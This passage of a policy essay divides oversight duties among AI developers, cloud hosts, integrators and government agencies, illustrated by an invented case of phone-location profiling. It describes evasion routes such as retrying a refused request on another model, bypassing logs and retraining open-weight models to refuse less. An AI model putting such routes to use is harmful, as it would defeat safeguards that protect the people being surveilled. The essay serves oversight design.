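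Palantir would have its own reasons to hesitate before reporting a violation. The existing protections cover individual employees, and a company that reported its biggest customer might lose the next contract. A good-faith report of a crime shouldn't count as conduct against the June memorandum's policy, but an integrator might not want to test that. Even if the inspector general confirmed the violation, Palantir might not be free to suspend the model, because the memorandum bars supplier shut-offs without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

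A recipient outside the executive branch would be harder for an agency to control. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances and a head whom the president cannot dismiss alone, but its access to intelligence work is limited. A company that receives certain surveillance orders can challenge them in secret before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2008. Congress could let an integrator ask a similar court whether an AI surveillance project was lawful, and protect the integrator from losing business for asking. That would require a new statute, and the judges would still see only the projects that companies chose or were required to bring.

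## How should the duties be divided among developer, cloud host, integrator and agency?

An inspector general or a court can act only on what someone in the chain has noticed, recorded and passed on, so the parties have to agree beforehand who does each of these jobs. Legal scholars and risk managers have several tests for assigning such duties, but when the user is a government, different tests can assign the same duty to different parties.

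### Three tests

The best-known test comes from accident law. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, wanted to replace arguments about fault with a simpler rule that places liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, says he aimed to minimise the combined cost of injuries, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. If an integrator could have prevented a harmful edit by changing one setting, while the developer would have had to train a new model, the integrator would pay even if it had not been careless.

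Calabresi was mainly concerned with accidents. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered deliberate misconduct and asked when the law should also punish somebody who could have prevented it, such as the accountant of a fraudulent company. A gatekeeper, in this sense, is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman set four conditions for making one liable:

- Penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak to deter serious misconduct.
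- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A third test, designed for AI, comes from *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which offers voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of the largest models. Under this test, an organisation should take on any risk-management task for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or could develop that capability. It should also take on tasks for which it is much better equipped than others in the chain. A company that could build a necessary tool therefore can't excuse itself by not having built it.

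The three tests give different answers about who should detect a prohibited use. Calabresi's test would probably assign this duty to the agency, because a supervisor there can ask an analyst what a project is for. But liability is a poor deterrent for an agency, which pays any damages from public money and may want the use that the rule forbids.

Kraakman's test rules out the agency, because a wrongdoer cannot be its own gatekeeper, and makes the integrator the obvious candidate. But the integrator may not meet the third condition, because a government can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. A lawful use that breaks only a usage policy may also not count as misconduct. Barrett and colleagues' rule could give the duty to all three companies, because the integrator has the logs, the developer could build a classifier, and the host could run it.

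Whether the agency or the integrator should be responsible for preventing a prohibited use should depend on who wants it. The agency can most easily stop an employee who misuses a model for private reasons, but the integrator is the better choice if the agency's leaders want the use. Nobody knows in advance which case will arise, so the agency should be responsible for its staff, and evidence of what they did should be kept where the agency's managers can't quietly alter it.

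### The danger of sharing a duty

If several parties share a duty, each may leave it to the others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses this "many hands" problem and cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately create it in AI supply chains, where it helps them avoid blame.

Even honest companies can fall into this trap, as Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) show in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. For example, an integrator could prevent a $100,000 harm for $60,000 and a developer could prevent it for $70,000, but neither knows the other's costs. Each expects a court to blame whichever company could have prevented the harm more cheaply, and sees a 50 per cent chance of being that company. Each therefore expects to pay at most $50,000 on average if it does nothing, which is less than prevention would cost. So both do nothing, and the harm occurs even though either could have prevented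 it for less than $100,000.

The paper calls this "the tragedy of common safety", because one party pays for a precaution that protects both from liability. Its preferred remedy is a fine for breaking a rule of conduct, whether or not any harm follows. A company that would be fined for not keeping logs has the same reason to keep them whatever the other companies do.

That model assumes an ideal regulator and parties who cannot talk to each other, like two drivers about to collide. Companies in an AI supply chain negotiate contracts, so they can agree in advance who does what. The model also covers only harms that either party could prevent alone, whereas many of the seven duties depend on one another. Detecting a prohibited use achieves little if nobody investigates it. *Multiple Gatekeepers* makes a similar point about securities fraud, where one gatekeeper's power to deter wrongdoing may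 depend on the others.

Giving one company every duty would also be a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that escapes liability will invest too little in preventing it. If only the integrator were liable, the developer would have less reason to test its model.

Colorado's 2026 law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated tools have influenced. It divides fault between developers and deployers after the event, in proportion to their contribution, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). This seems fair, but a company may not learn its share until it is in court, and that kind of uncertainty discourages precautions in Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model.

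A better arrangement would name one party to lead on each duty and give every other party a specific, smaller task. Each company would face a penalty for neglecting its own task, even if another party's failure contributed more to the harm.

### What recorded incidents show

Research on past incidents supports some of this reasoning, though it offers little evidence about government misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. It used Claude models to label each incident, including who had provided the AI system, who had deployed it, and any "upstream providers", which supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 means perfect agreement).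 When an agency misuses a platform, the agency would usually be the deployer, the integrator the provider, and the model's developer an upstream provider.

The researchers then compared 1,901 of these incidents with companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to see whether each company had warned investors about that type of harm before it happened. Companies had done so in 58 per cent of incidents when they provided the system, 38 per cent when they both provided and deployed it, and 24 per cent when they only deployed it. Companies that only use AI may therefore understand its risks least, although some may have relied on general warnings about defective products.

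Including upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. This doesn't show that model developers seldom contribute to harm, because the study excluded companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not count an incident again if it was already in the sample.

There is even less evidence on deliberate misuse. Malicious use accounted for 43 per cent of all incidents but only 8 per cent of those the researchers could match with SEC filings. In 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases, they could not link the harm to any named provider or deployer. Government agencies do not file with the SEC, so an agency's misuse could enter the matched sample only if a listed company was also involved. The databases rely on media coverage, so they would miss a secret surveillance project.

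In their SEC filings, companies reported only 33 of the study's 1,901 incidents. For 62 of the 64 incidents involving disinformation or surveillance, the filings didn't mention that risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms mainly when somebody can make them pay. SEC filings are for investors, and companies may have told regulators about some incidents privately. Still, the results give little reason to expect an integrator to report surveillance unless a law or contract requires it.

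### An invented case: profiles from phone locations

An intelligence agency has bought a year of phone-location records from a data broker. An analyst asks the integrator's platform to find every phone that visited a foreign consulate in an American city more than twice, identify the owners, and write a page about each person's home, job and regular companions. Most of the owners are Americans. The agency's lawyers think the project is lawful, though no court has ruled on it. A supervisor has approved the project. The developer's usage policy forbids domestic surveillance.

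The developer has to lead in setting the rule, because the agency has no reason to ban a project it wants and believes is lawful. But the developer must write the rule precisely, since a ban on "domestic surveillance" might or might not cover records that anyone can buy. The integrator then has to put the ban into its contract with the agency, and the agency should accept or reject it in writing before anyone uses the platform. If the agency insists on "any lawful use", the developer can refuse to supply the model. Otherwise, Congress would have to decide whether agencies may do what the developer wants to ban.

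The integrator is best placed to block the project, because its platform matches the phone records with an address list. Without that match, the model has nobody to profile. The integrator could lock the matching function until an official outside the project approves its use. The model's refusal is a weaker safeguard, because a single prompt might look like a delivery driver's schedule.

The integrator can lock the right function only if the agency labels the file as purchased data about Americans and the developer explains which tasks its policy covers. If the lock fails, the agency can still restrict access to the file, and the model may still refuse some requests.

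The integrator should also lead on detecting prohibited uses, because it can monitor the whole project, including the data, the matching function and the number of finished profiles. The developer can supply a classifier trained to recognise such projects, and the agency has to permit the automated checks.

The cloud host can provide an independent count of requests. If the integrator's log lists 200 requests and the host bills for 40,000, somebody has deleted records or bypassed the log. The host's totals are also the fallback if the integrator fails to check for prohibited uses, but it might still take an employee or a reporter to reveal what the requests were for, as in Microsoft's Israeli case.

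**Investigating.** According to Reed and colleagues, oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. The developer's staff understand the model but often lack visibility, authority and the capacity to act on a government network. An agency office outside the analyst's chain of command could have all four, provided the integrator gives it the logs and the developer explains any odd behaviour by the model. That office can also read the supervisor's approval, the lawyers' opinion and the contract with the data broker. The case should go to the inspector general if the office fails to investigate, or straight away if a senior official approved the project.

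The agency should lead enforcement against its own staff. If an analyst went beyond what a supervisor approved, the agency can suspend the analyst's account and start disciplinary proceedings. But if the analyst followed instructions and the agency never accepted the developer's ban on the use, the agency has no rule of its own to enforce.

The developer could then ask the integrator to disable the matching function for this project and leave the rest of the platform running. The integrator needs a contract that allows this, and the host must not restore the function through another account. If the integrator can't or won't act, the developer can decline to renew its contract with the integrator, though the project may be finished by then. A court could stop an unlawful project sooner if somebody sued.

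**Reporting.** The integrator has most of the evidence, so it should send serious alerts to the inspector general and only yearly totals to the developer. Governments already make companies in other industries police their business partners. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require companies to reserve the right to inspect those partners, and to pressure or punish the ones that break the law. It warns that a badly designed system gives companies power without accountability. That risk is smaller if the integrator must pass on evidence but a public official judges it. The integrator needs legal protection for its reports, and if it doesn't report, the fallback is a whistleblower.

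*Governing AI Agents* suggests judging each party's responsibility for harm by its ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. The agency has both, so it should be the first to compensate anyone the project unlawfully harms.

The companies should still be liable for their own mistakes. Suppose the platform matches a phone to the wrong address and an innocent person loses a security clearance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the law tends to expose the person who approved the last step to liability, but not the designer of the faulty retrieval system. The integrator should be liable for the bad match, even if an analyst approved the profile. The injured person would need access to the logs to pursue that claim. The government is immune from many lawsuits, so the fallback would be a compensation scheme created by Congress. If the project was lawful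 and the profiles were accurate, the people in them would probably have no claim.

### Who would read the alerts?

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when prohibited requests are rare. In an illustrative case, a platform handles 200,000 requests a day, of which 10 are prohibited. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others.

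| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90% of 10 | 9 |
| False alerts | 0.5% of 199,990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9 out of 1,009 | Just under 1% |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 1,009 × 5 minutes | About 84 hours a day |

The platform would need 11 people reading alerts for eight hours every day, or about 15 full-time staff to cover weekends. On a classified system, they would all need security clearances and permission to read the agency's prompts.

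A less sensitive classifier would reduce the reviewers' work. If it caught only 6 of the 10 prohibited requests but wrongly flagged just 0.05 per cent of the others, reviewers would have 106 alerts and about nine hours of reading. It would miss four prohibited requests instead of one. That is probably acceptable for the location project, which would generate many similar requests, because a reviewer has to recognise only one of them, but it would be a bad trade for catching a single request for help with a biological weapon.

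Reviewers could also examine whole projects instead of individual requests. If the roughly 1,000 alerts came from 50 projects and each project took 20 minutes to review, the work would fall to about 17 hours a day. Reviewers would also be more likely to notice that harmless-looking requests together produced a list of people.

The developer is a poor choice for the first review of alerts because the workload would require a cleared team for every classified network that used its model. The cloud host has the same problem and knows even less about the projects. The integrator may already have cleared engineers on site, but reading every alert would expose them to secrets they don't otherwise need. An inspector general's office could not spend 84 hours a day reviewing alerts when 99 per cent of them are false.

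That leaves the agency's own compliance staff, working outside the projects they review. They may dismiss alerts that their leaders would rather ignore. To guard against this, the inspector general could receive every confirmed case and also reread 20 randomly chosen alerts that the agency had dismissed that day, which would take less than two hours. If the agency were wrongly dismissing all nine true alerts each day, the inspector general would have about a one-in-six chance of drawing at least one of them on a given day, and a more than 90 per cent chance over two weeks. This works only if the integrator sends the alerts to both offices at the same time, so that the agency can't remove any before the inspector general draws the sample.

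### The duties by party

The table applies to an ordinary integrator's platform, such as the one in the invented case.

| Duty | Developer | Cloud host | Integrator | Agency | If the lead fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Leads: writes precise bans | States its own limits | Puts the bans in the agency's contract | Accepts or rejects each ban in writing | Congress legislates |
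| Blocking | Trains refusals and explains its policy | Keeps customers' accounts separate | Leads: locks sensitive functions | Labels its data | The agency restricts the data; the model may refuse |
| Detecting | Supplies and updates the classifier | Counts requests independently | Leads: monitors whole projects | Permits automated checks | The host's totals, an employee or a reporter |
| Investigating | Explains the model's behaviour | Helps check that logs are complete | Hands over the logs | Leads: uses an office outside the project | Inspector general |
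| Enforcing | Asks for a project's suspension | Does not restore access by another route | Disables a function where its contract allows | Leads: suspends or disciplines staff | A court, or the developer at renewal |
| Reporting | Receives yearly totals | Reports mismatched records | Leads: sends serious alerts to the inspector general | Protects people who report | Whistleblowers |
| Answering for harm | Pays for weaknesses it concealed | Pays for its own security failures | Pays for its own design faults | Leads: compensates victims | A scheme created by Congress |

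### How the division changes with the system

If the platform runs on an isolated network, the developer can't update the classifier remotely. It should deliver the classifier with the model, along with test prompts and a timetable for replacing both. The integrator then has to run the tests and install the updates, since an old classifier may miss new ways of disguising a request. If the agency also owns the data centre, nobody outside the agency can independently count requests. The inspector general's staff would have to work inside the network, and only totals could leave it.

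An agency or integrator that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less. The developer can't monitor such users, so its main duties come before release. It should test the model, document its weaknesses and state any forbidden uses in the licence. Barrett and colleagues' rule fits this case well, because before release nobody else has the same information about the model.

After release, the integrator should take over most of the duties in the developer's column of the table. It chose the model, so it should check the model's refusals, add filters and maintain a classifier. If the licence doesn't forbid surveillance, the location project doesn't break any of the developer's rules, and only the law and the agency's own rules can stop it.

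Some integrators offer several models. If an analyst on Palantir's platform asked Claude to write a profile and it declined, the analyst might try again with another model. Neither developer would know about both attempts, and only the integrator could connect them. The integrator should treat a refusal followed by the same request to a different model as a reason for an alert.

Developers' policies may also conflict. It would be fairer for the integrator to let each project use only the models whose policies permit it, and to record which model answered each request, than to apply the strictest policy to every project. Under the strictest policy, one cautious developer would restrict the use of its competitors' models. Blycha and colleagues propose a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, so that liability for a failure can fall on that party. A register of suppliers would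 not be enough on a platform that switches models, because an injured person would also need to know which model produced the harmful answer.

The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil itself, so it is both the agency and the integrator, and it would lead on every duty in the table except setting the developer's policy. This might look efficient under Calabresi's test, because one organisation has the data, the logs and the authority. But it is the most worrying arrangement under Kraakman's test, because the only remaining gatekeepers are the suppliers, and they may be unable to see the prompts.

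At least two duties should therefore move outside the department's management. The developer or cloud host could run the classifier, as OpenAI says it can in its classified cloud. The alerts could go to the inspector general and the department at the same time, and the inspector general should also keep a copy of the logs.

The duties are a little easier to assign on USAi, the civilian platform. GSA, which runs it, could take on the integrator's duties when the analyst works elsewhere in government. GSA would still answer to the same president as the agency it was checking, and another body would need to review requests from GSA's own staff.
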